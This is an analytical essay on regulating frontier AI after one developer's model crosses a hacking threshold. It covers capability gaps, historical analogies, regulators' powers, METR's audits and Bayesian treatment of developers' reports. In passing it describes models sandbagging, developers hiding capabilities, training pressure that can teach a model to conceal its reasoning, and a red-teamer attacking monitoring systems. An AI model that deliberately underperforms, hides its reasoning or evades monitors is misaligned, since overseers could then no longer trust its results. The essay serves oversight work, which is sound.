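The case for treating the leading developers alike got stronger during 2026 because they are so close together. In the October figures from Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* equates 8 points on the index with about four months of progress, so the three companies were within three points, or roughly six weeks, of one another.

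Most of the developers further behind release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared hacking ability, and *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks.

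| Models and measure | Distance behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the same index and date | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | about 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Two leading open-weight models, hacking tests, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3, hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
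| Open-weight models, benchmarks with public data | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, benchmarks with private data | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

These figures also support the case against generalising. An open-weight developer could be three months behind on a general index and six months behind in hacking. If a model from one of the three leaders crossed a hacking threshold today, a halt for all developers would come about half a year too early for Zhipu, which has the best open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

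The choice of tests can double the apparent gap between two models. Benchmarks with public data probably overstate the abilities of models trained on similar questions, so a company could show customers its results on public benchmarks and show a regulator its results on private ones.

The gaps are also short compared with the halts people have proposed. If C is 93 days behind A and keeps up its pace, it will reach A's present level in about three months, halfway through a six-month halt. C could correctly argue in December that A's result does not apply to it, and that argument could be out of date by March. One crossing predicts the next only with some probability, but any exemption based on a gap like C's would need an expiry date.

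Raschka's dates depend on when companies released their models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was private, so the gaps between public models may be too small if A's crossing happens in its laboratory. They could also be too large if C has a better unreleased model.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

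The US government faced a similar dispute after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010 and BP's well began to pour oil into the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the Interior Department suspended all drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. This also stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits, most of which had no connection to BP.

Other oil companies said BP was the exception. The Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) quotes ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, telling a House subcommittee on 15 June, "We would not have drilled the way they did." He called the disaster a dramatic departure from the industry's norms.

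The subcommittee's chairman, Edward Markey, described the companies' five spill plans as 90% identical (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2013). The same contractor had written all of them. BP's plan and three others discussed protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Tillerson admitted that this was an embarrassment and, according to Courthouse News, that the industry was "not well equipped" to handle such a spill. So Exxon may have been right that it would have drilled more carefully, but it was no better prepared than BP for a blowout.

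Companies that supplied boats and services to the rigs sued, and on 22 June 2010 Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. B's lawyers would give similar reasons to his. He found that the government's findings concerned Deepwater Horizon and BP, and that it had not explained why they applied to the other rigs. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. He also noted that most of the permitted rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion, and that the government had not considered stopping rigs individually until each met the new safety rules.

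The government did have some evidence about other rigs. In one study, the device meant to cut the drill pipe and seal a well in an emergency failed on three of the six rigs tested. With so few rigs, the true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 12% to 88%. In a second study, the devices failed on 7.5% of 214 pipe samples. The judge could not see how this justified stopping every well in water deeper than 500 feet, particularly when the government had treated 1,000 feet as the start of deep water in its own safety report. Eight of the experts who had reviewed the report also said publicly that they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium.

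An environmental lawyer used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, David Guest said that if a 747 crashed because of a failure, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Guest was referring to aircraft of one design, while the judge was referring to all aircraft. The Interior Department's second order, on 12 July, was closer to Guest's version because it covered rigs with certain kinds of safety equipment instead of wells below a certain depth. The department lifted that order in October.

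In January 2011 the seven members of a presidential commission agreed unanimously that one rogue company had not caused the spill, *The Next Oil Spill* (Lavelle, 2011) reported. *President's Oil Spill Commission Reports of Management and Systematic Failures* (ProgramBusiness) quotes the commission as saying that "the root causes are systemic" and that a similar disaster might well happen again without major reform. The finding doesn't prove that any of the 33 wells would have blown out, but it does mean that the companies' main argument was mostly wrong. It came more than six months after they had won in court with that argument.

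A regulator that halts B and C because of A's crossing could lose in the same way if it has no evidence linking their models to A's. The judge ruled only that the government had to explain why it was stopping a whole industry. A regulator would do better to gather the evidence before any crossing, when less depends on the answer. If Congress wrote the halt into law, a court could not strike it down for an agency's poor explanation. The law could also say whether the developer or the regulator has to prove its case.

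### Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In the argument over Soviet nuclear tests, the side that said its conditions were different turned out to be largely right. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither ratified it for many years, but both said they would respect the limit. The United States could not measure Soviet explosions directly, so it estimated their size from the earthquake waves they produced.

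American scientists needed explosions of known size to convert the strength of a seismic wave into kilotons, and most of those had taken place in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and absorbs more of a wave's energy. An explosion at the Soviet site therefore looked bigger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada.

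The error could be large because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose the difference between the sites is 0.35 units of magnitude, and a tenfold increase in explosive force adds 0.8 units. A Soviet test would then look about 2.7 times as big as it was (10^(0.35/0.8)). A legal test of 120 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 330.

American scientists knew about the problem and corrected for it, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many American seismologists thought the evidence fitted a country keeping to the treaty. The Soviet government knew the true sizes of its tests and denied a violation, but its denial could not settle the question because it had every reason to deny one. The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange data on a few past tests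 to calibrate their estimates, but only once they had ratified it.

In 1988 American scientists finally took their instruments to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists took theirs to Nevada. Each country set off one explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotons, the American one on 17 August and the Soviet one on 14 September. Both teams measured both explosions at close range, using underground cables that the shock wave crushed as it spread. The United States then had a Soviet explosion of known size to compare with the distant recordings. The treaty came into force in December 1990, with new rules that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site.

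B could likewise be right that A's test doesn't suit B's model. Prompts and tools that A's engineers developed for their own model may reveal much less of what B's model can do, although this would usually make B's model look weaker than it is. As an equivalent of the 1988 experiment, one independent team could test both models, with the same budget for each and help from each company's engineers. This should take weeks, whereas the two governments took 14 years to get from the treaty to a joint measurement.

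But the results would not last as long. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same after 1988, so one good measurement there remained useful for years. B's model would change with its next round of training, so the two companies might have to repeat the comparison every few months.

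## What regulators and auditors can see and check

An independent team that tested A's and B's models side by side could settle most comparability disputes, but only if someone has the right to ask B for its model. Suppose A's model crosses the hacking threshold in December 2026 and B says its model is well behind. To check B's claim, a regulator would want to know how much compute B has used in training, which models it has (including unreleased ones), the results of its hacking tests, how much effort its staff put into elicitation, and how they use the models in their own work.

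Most of these records would expose one kind of understatement. A full list of models would show whether B had tested its best one, and the test logs would show any tests B ran but didn't report. Token budgets and staff hours would show how thoroughly B had searched for capabilities. Records of internal use would help check B's overall account of what its models can do.

### What the law lets a regulator demand

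*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how American and European rules treat models that a company uses only internally. The table follows that comparison, which describes the rules as of January 2026, and adds the European Commission's power to examine models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the authority know who is covered? | No register | Developers register, but not their models | Developers notify the Commission of their largest models |
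| What it learns about internal models | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries | Mainly a general safety framework |
| Test results | Summaries only | Summaries only | Detailed report once a model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |
| Can it examine a model itself? | No | No | Yes |

New York's law is not yet in force, so if A's model crossed this month, officials there could demand nothing from B under it.

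California's law is already in force, but the summaries it requires arrive slowly. If B started using a new model the day after filing one, the state might not hear about it for three months. The average wait would be about 45 days, roughly the gap between the three leading developers in October. B could therefore catch up with A before California learned that B's new model existed. The summary would also give B's conclusions about risk, which the regulator would be trying to check, without the test data behind them.

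Kwon and Casper found further gaps in the wording. The duties in both states depend on how "extensively" a company uses a model internally, but neither law defines the word or specifies which changes to a model between two reports would require an update.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can demand access to a model, backed by the fine described earlier, and request the developer's technical documentation, which must include the compute used in training. Developers who sign the code of practice, a set of detailed commitments for showing compliance with the Act, also agree to draw out their models' capabilities thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating them.

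These powers are weakest for a model that B has never sold. The detailed report is due when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research and development. B could readily argue that a model it uses to speed up its own AI research fits the exception. Developers must also reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide which changes are material.

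Charnock and colleagues note that even where a duty to report clearly applies, neither SB 53 nor the code of practice specifies what a company should disclose about its internal models. They propose questions that would help a regulator judge B, covering how internal models score on benchmarks relevant to AI research, what share of the company's internal computing goes to running those models, how long they work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest updating the benchmark scores at every major internal release or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

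### The circular problem

Kwon and Casper describe a circle in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". B would have duties towards the regulator over an internal model only if the model exists and B uses it in a way the law covers. The regulator needs B's records to show this, but it can compel B to hand them over only if it first shows that the law covers the model. B can answer that it has nothing to report.

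Regulators can check claims about released models against evidence from customers, independent researchers and journalists. Internal models leave little evidence outside the company. The public learned about the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack because it broke into another company's systems, and regulators can't rely on such incidents to reveal internal models.

Broad legal powers don't necessarily help regulators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let officials request a company's code, data and trained models. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which companies to investigate, and that the bill's enforcement applies only when a company releases a system to outsiders.

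Other industries give regulators access before anything has gone wrong, so regulators don't have to prove a danger before they can look for one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has on-site inspectors at nuclear plants who can see real-time monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

A's crossing would give a regulator a good reason to examine B, but not by itself the right to do so. The drilling case suggests that the same problem could arise in court, where a judge might refuse to extend a halt to B without evidence about B's own models, and the regulator might be unable to collect that evidence until it had won. A law could solve this problem by letting the regulator examine every developer above a certain training size after any crossing. Regulators can't observe training size perfectly either, but large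 data centres need chips, buildings and electricity, and the suppliers keep records.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to give the federal government more access, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

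The bills differ in when officials would see a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, but a check at release comes late for a rule meant to stop training. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluation might produce a clear result with no fixed threshold to compare it to.

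The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest on access. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models long before release. It would also make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways and harm third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the leading developers have replaced their best models several times in the last 18 months.

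### The White House accord

For now, outside checks in the United States mostly depend on companies' promises. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which committed them to work with independent auditors or evaluators but gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration in early December.

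By 31 December 2026, each company is to have:

- formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hired an external auditor
- announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Stan describes no penalty for missing a date, though missing one published by the White House would at least be embarrassing. The accord also leaves out Amazon, whose Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model, and every Chinese developer.

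### Which audit catches what

Auditors can test a developer's models from outside, read its documents, or work inside the company for months. The table lists these kinds of audit alongside the forms of understatement described earlier.

| Form of understatement | Outside testing | Review of documents | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a test | Caught if the tester chooses the tests | Caught if the company recorded the decision | Usually caught |
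| Testing a weaker copy | Missed unless the tester can identify the copy | Caught if the logs identify it | Usually caught |
| Light elicitation | Caught if the tester tries harder than the developer did | Effort visible, missing result not | Effort visible, and they can ask for more |
| Tests that miss the ability | Caught by better tests | Partly caught | Usually caught |
| Soft wording of a close result | Partly caught | Caught by comparing drafts with data | Usually caught |
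| Sandbagging arranged by the developer | Often missed | Missed unless someone wrote it down | Sometimes caught |
| A model holding back by itself | Often missed | Mostly missed | Sometimes caught |

METR's audits are the best available guide to how auditing works in practice, because METR has done all three kinds and published the terms.

### Outside testing

When an outside tester chooses the tests and decides when to stop, the developer no longer controls those choices, but the results still depend on the tester's skill and budget. In a risk report shared with METR in 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed overall but added that very expensive tooling, such as having the model answer 1,000 times and take a vote,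 might let it do hour-long software tasks reliably. METR didn't think this made the model dangerous, but the example shows how much a result can depend on what a tester is willing to spend.

Chance also complicates comparisons between a tester's score and a developer's. Suppose B reports that its model solved 17 of 40 hacking tasks, and an outside tester using 40 similar tasks gets 26. Even if both worked equally hard, luck would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. That justifies questioning B, but not accusing it of anything. With 200 tasks each and the same success rates, luck would almost never explain the gap.

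The tester also has to know which model it has. One safeguard is a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing any number in the file changes the hash. The tester could compare the hash of its copy with the hash of the copy B's staff use, but it would need access to B's systems to do so.

Testers who see only released models miss whatever the companies have built since. METR's pilot in early 2026 partly solved this problem, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. The access included the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR presumably had to take each company's word for which model was its best.

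Sandbagging is harder to catch, so METR has tried asking about it directly. In the 2025 review, it gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of statements to confirm. They covered whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform during training, whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, and whether any special tools or settings would improve performance further.

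A company could give false answers, but METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew better could notice. A company that has denied a capability in writing in front of its own staff is in a much more difficult position than one that has stayed quiet about it.

### Reading the documents

METR's 2025 review was mainly of documents. METR read the unredacted risk report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team whose job is to look for weaknesses, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed its autonomy threshold.

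METR's review improved the report. An early draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

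That is a good result for catching honest errors, but METR was much less able to check whether the answers were true. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview could easily miss something only a few people knew.

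METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure that adjusts training compute for better methods. These estimates supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the model before it. A regulator judging B's claim to be behind A would rely on similar figures, and METR had to accept Anthropic's even though it had the best access of any reviewer at the time.

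When METR published the review, it said it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". That assumption was probably safe, because Opus 4's risk was low and Anthropic had little to gain from misleading anyone. It would be a poor assumption for a company that could avoid a halt by misleading reviewers.

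Some later reviews relied on even less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Such a review can catch weak reasoning, or a public conclusion that is firmer than the private one, but it can't detect a test that the report never mentions.

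### Working inside the company

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

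METR's autumn study of research speed at Anthropic gives some idea of what insiders can find. Brinsa reports that one especially useful record was the date each model became available to most employees. With those dates, METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The same record from B would immediately show whether its public model was its best.

Enthusiastic staff reports about internal use could mislead a regulator as badly as official caution could. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress had sped up only about twofold.

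People with access can also test systems themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A document review could hardly have found weaknesses that the company didn't know about. An evaluator who could run B's models on B's own equipment might also discover an ability that B's staff had never looked for.

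Embedded evaluators would still miss some things. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR during the autumn study, although METR got more access than it had expected. If a small group at B had arranged for a model to sandbag, an evaluator might never speak to them. If B's staff sincerely believed a score that was too low, interviewing them would not reveal the error. The evaluator would need the power to order a new test, perhaps after training the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

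The number of auditors also matters. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work over the study's eleven weeks was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year of work for one person. Bank supervision is a slightly worrying precedent, because the German banks in the earlier example understated their loan risks using models that their supervisors had approved.

A more basic problem is that auditors need something definite to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An embedded evaluator could confirm that B tested a particular copy of its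 model on 12 October with 50 million tokens per task. But the evaluator would have to judge whether the model is "well behind" A's, and might judge this no better than B.

Capability thresholds would be easier to check if they came with fixed tests and fixed budgets. Hacking is probably the easiest capability to check, because a tester can see whether a break-in succeeded. Estimating how much of a speed-up came from AI, as METR did at Anthropic, is much harder.

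### Who decides what the public learns

An auditor may learn the truth about B but be unable to tell anyone. METR's publication terms have varied between projects.

In 2025 METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR thought this reasonable given the sensitive material, and both sides informally understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the risk report. METR judged them small and justified after considering their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and openness, and whether they affected any disagreement. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment covered some details of how the models differed and the compute estimates, which METR had been unable to verify.

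For the pilot in early 2026, METR gave each of the four companies a private report. The companies could approve which nonpublic evidence went into the public report, but they had no editorial control over the public report itself.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under stricter terms, which predated the October announcement. Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. It used neither power, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. But readers know about the veto right only because METR disclosed it, and if Anthropic had blocked the review, they might never have heard of it.

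In the study of research speed, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence, saying it did so to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

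Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The terms for the six embedded staff appear similar. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

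The right to flag redactions stops a company from making a hidden problem look like no problem, but it wouldn't be enough to support a halt. If METR found that B's model had crossed the hacking threshold, B might call the finding itself confidential, arguing that it would reveal how far B had progressed. The auditor's contract would have to rule this out in advance and let the auditor give a regulator the full evidence, since officials can't halt a company based on a conclusion whose evidence they haven't seen. The published version could still be redacted to protect B's secrets from A.

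### Auditors who depend on the company

Most of these arrangements exist because a company agreed to them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not independent, has too few staff, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants are much stricter. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

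Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the autumn study but did receive free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have given it access and tokens.

METR's reliance on companies for access is probably a bigger worry than the tokens. It can't do its best work without access, and any company that disliked a finding could be less generous next time. However, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in November over whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold. This was a few weeks after METR staff had moved into Anthropic's offices and two weeks before Anthropic went public, when a captured auditor would have been unlikely to speak up. But Anthropic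 faced no halt, and nobody has yet tested the relationship with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

Letting companies pick their own auditors also makes missed crossings more likely. Suppose five auditors are competent and honest, but each has an independent 20% chance of missing a crossing at B. An auditor assigned at random would miss it 20% of the time. If B could sound out all five and hire whichever seemed least worried, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one of them would miss it. B could then receive a mistaken report from a respected firm without anyone having lied.

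The pool of qualified auditors is also small. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy that makes much of its money helping other companies adopt technology. Anthropic is also in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also help with auditors' dependence, because a second auditor could rerun them and spot a lenient first result.

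### Employees who speak up

Employees can expose what an auditor is least likely to find, such as an instruction to make a model fail. SB 53's whistleblower protection applies to "covered employees", roughly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a hidden result might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's law.

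An embedded evaluator may know as much as an employee but works for another organization, has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and may not count as a covered employee. A METR evaluator who reported a hidden crossing at B might therefore have less legal protection than the B employee who hid it would have had for reporting it.

Auditors can at least ask about internal complaints. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. That answer came from the company itself and covered only complaints made through its own channels. A regulator would learn more from its own hotline, particularly if B's staff knew that an auditor would soon ask the same questions.

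### Checks across borders

All of this assumes that the authority has power over the developer. New York's law applies only in New York. The European Commission can put strong pressure on an American company that sells models in Europe, but it has much less leverage over a developer that doesn't. The White House accord does not include Chinese developers.

Anyone can test a released open-weight model from anywhere, as Anthropic's researchers did with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Testers can give it as many tokens as they like, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and publish what they find without asking permission. So outsiders can check the released models of open-weight developers better than those of the American leaders, but they have no such access to whatever Zhipu or Moonshot is training now.

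Evaluators already work in several countries. METR is partnering with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI models. This work spreads skills and methods but gives no government the right to examine another country's companies.

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a deal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes its central mechanism. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment that any researcher could run. If one side disliked what the other was doing, the two sides would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

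Plan A would remove most of the opportunities for understatement. Developer A's engineers could test developer B's model themselves, and no one would be more motivated to find what B had missed. The plan would also expose every trade secret the companies now protect. Anthropic withheld most of METR's key evidence so that other developers would not learn how to go faster, and under Plan A they would learn all of it. But under the plan, a joint agreement would also control the pace of development, so a stolen idea would be worth less as long as the agreement held.

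The draft treaty discussed earlier would give international inspectors, but not competitors, access to training code. This protects secrets better but leaves the testing to people with less experience with the models. Both schemes cover only the projects that countries declare. A secret training run would have no test logs to inspect, so governments would have to find it from its chips and electricity use.

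## Does inference from one crossing become more or less necessary?

Few of these checks would be ready if A's model crossed the hacking threshold this month. The regulator would have A's result, a report from B that its own model is below the threshold, and no independent test of B's model. It would have to decide how much to trust B's report and how much to infer about B's capability from A's.

### What a report of "below" is worth

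Bayes' rule is a method for working out how much evidence should change a belief. You multiply the chance you gave each possibility beforehand by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then compare the results.

Suppose A's crossing, together with what the regulator knows about the gap between the two companies, gives a 60% chance that B's model is also above the threshold. B then reports "below". Honest testers make mistakes in both directions, so suppose they report "below" for 10% of models that are above the threshold and 95% of models that are below it. All inputs in this example are illustrative. A miss rate of zero would be unrealistic because, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

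Among 100 developers in B's position, 60 would have a model above the threshold, and 6 of those would wrongly report "below". The other 40 would have a model below it, and 38 of those would correctly report "below". Of the 44 reports of "below", 6 would be wrong, so a report of "below" lowers the chance that B's model is above the threshold from 60% to 6/44, or about 14%.

Suppose the prospect of a halt changes how developers report, and they report "below" for 80% of the models that are above. Some test lightly, some choose convenient tests, and a few lie. There are then 48 wrong reports and 38 correct ones, so the chance that B's model is above despite its report is 48/86, or about 56%. B's report barely changes the regulator's initial estimate. If audits catch half of the false reports, 24 remain, and the chance falls to 24/62, or about 39%.

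The starting figure matters too, so the table repeats the calculation for a distant follower like C and for a rival so close that the regulator is almost sure its model matches A's.

| Chance before the report | After "below", honest reporting | After "below", strategic reporting | Strategic reporting, half of false reports caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 13% | 7% |
| 60% | 14% | 56% | 39% |
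| 90% | 49% | 88% | 79% |

This matters even if the regulator thinks B is probably honest. If it sees a one-in-four chance that B reports strategically and otherwise trusts B, the overall miss rate is 27.5%, and a report of "below" leaves a 30% chance that the model is above the threshold. That is about twice the chance for a developer it trusts completely.

A doubtful report therefore leaves the regulator relying on its inference from A. Suppose the regulator starts from 60% when it should have started from 40%. With honest reporting, this mistake raises its final estimate by 7 points, from 7% to 14%. With strategic reporting, the mistake raises it by 20 points, from 36% to 56%, so nearly all of the original error remains.

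It can also change the decision. If letting a dangerous model continue is twice as bad as stopping a harmless one, the regulator should halt B when the chance that its model is dangerous is above one in three. The regulator would let B continue at 14% and stop it at 56% or 39%. Audits would have to catch about 60% of false reports before the regulator could let B continue on the basis of a "below" report.

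### Inputs that developers control

The regulator could cope with unreliable reports if it had good evidence of its own about how similar B's model is to A's. But much of the available evidence about similarity also comes from the developers.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what someone would have to track to predict a model's capabilities, including changes to its architecture, data quality, the training setup, and other algorithmic improvements, as well as total training compute. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to track all this, especially if developers had to report it honestly. So a regulator that turned to inference because it doubted B's test scores would still depend on B's honesty about how it built the model.

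Outsiders can badly misjudge how much compute developers use to train their models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

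An error like that would distort an inference about B. If A crossed the threshold with much less compute than everyone believed, more companies may be able to do the same, unless A's methods are unusually efficient. The regulator would have learned how much compute A used only because A chose to publish it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure in November that could partly solve this problem. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word fragment in a text, and its average error is called the loss. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, that none would cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss would also help compare A with B, since it combines the effects of compute, data and pretraining methods in one number.

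Loss has serious weaknesses as a measure of capability, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores vary with the data used and with how text is split into fragments. OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code, so their figures are not directly comparable. Loss also does not capture anything developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A regulator that relied on loss alone would have seen very little progress over that period.

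Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set limits. In one of his examples, reported in the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If that index moves roughly as Epoch AI's does, where 8 points is about four months of progress, the two models are nearly eight months apart. GPT-4.5 even had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

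The second drawback Kaplan raises is more worrying for a regulator that has to infer B's capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay, explains that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results and that he thinks may be riskier.

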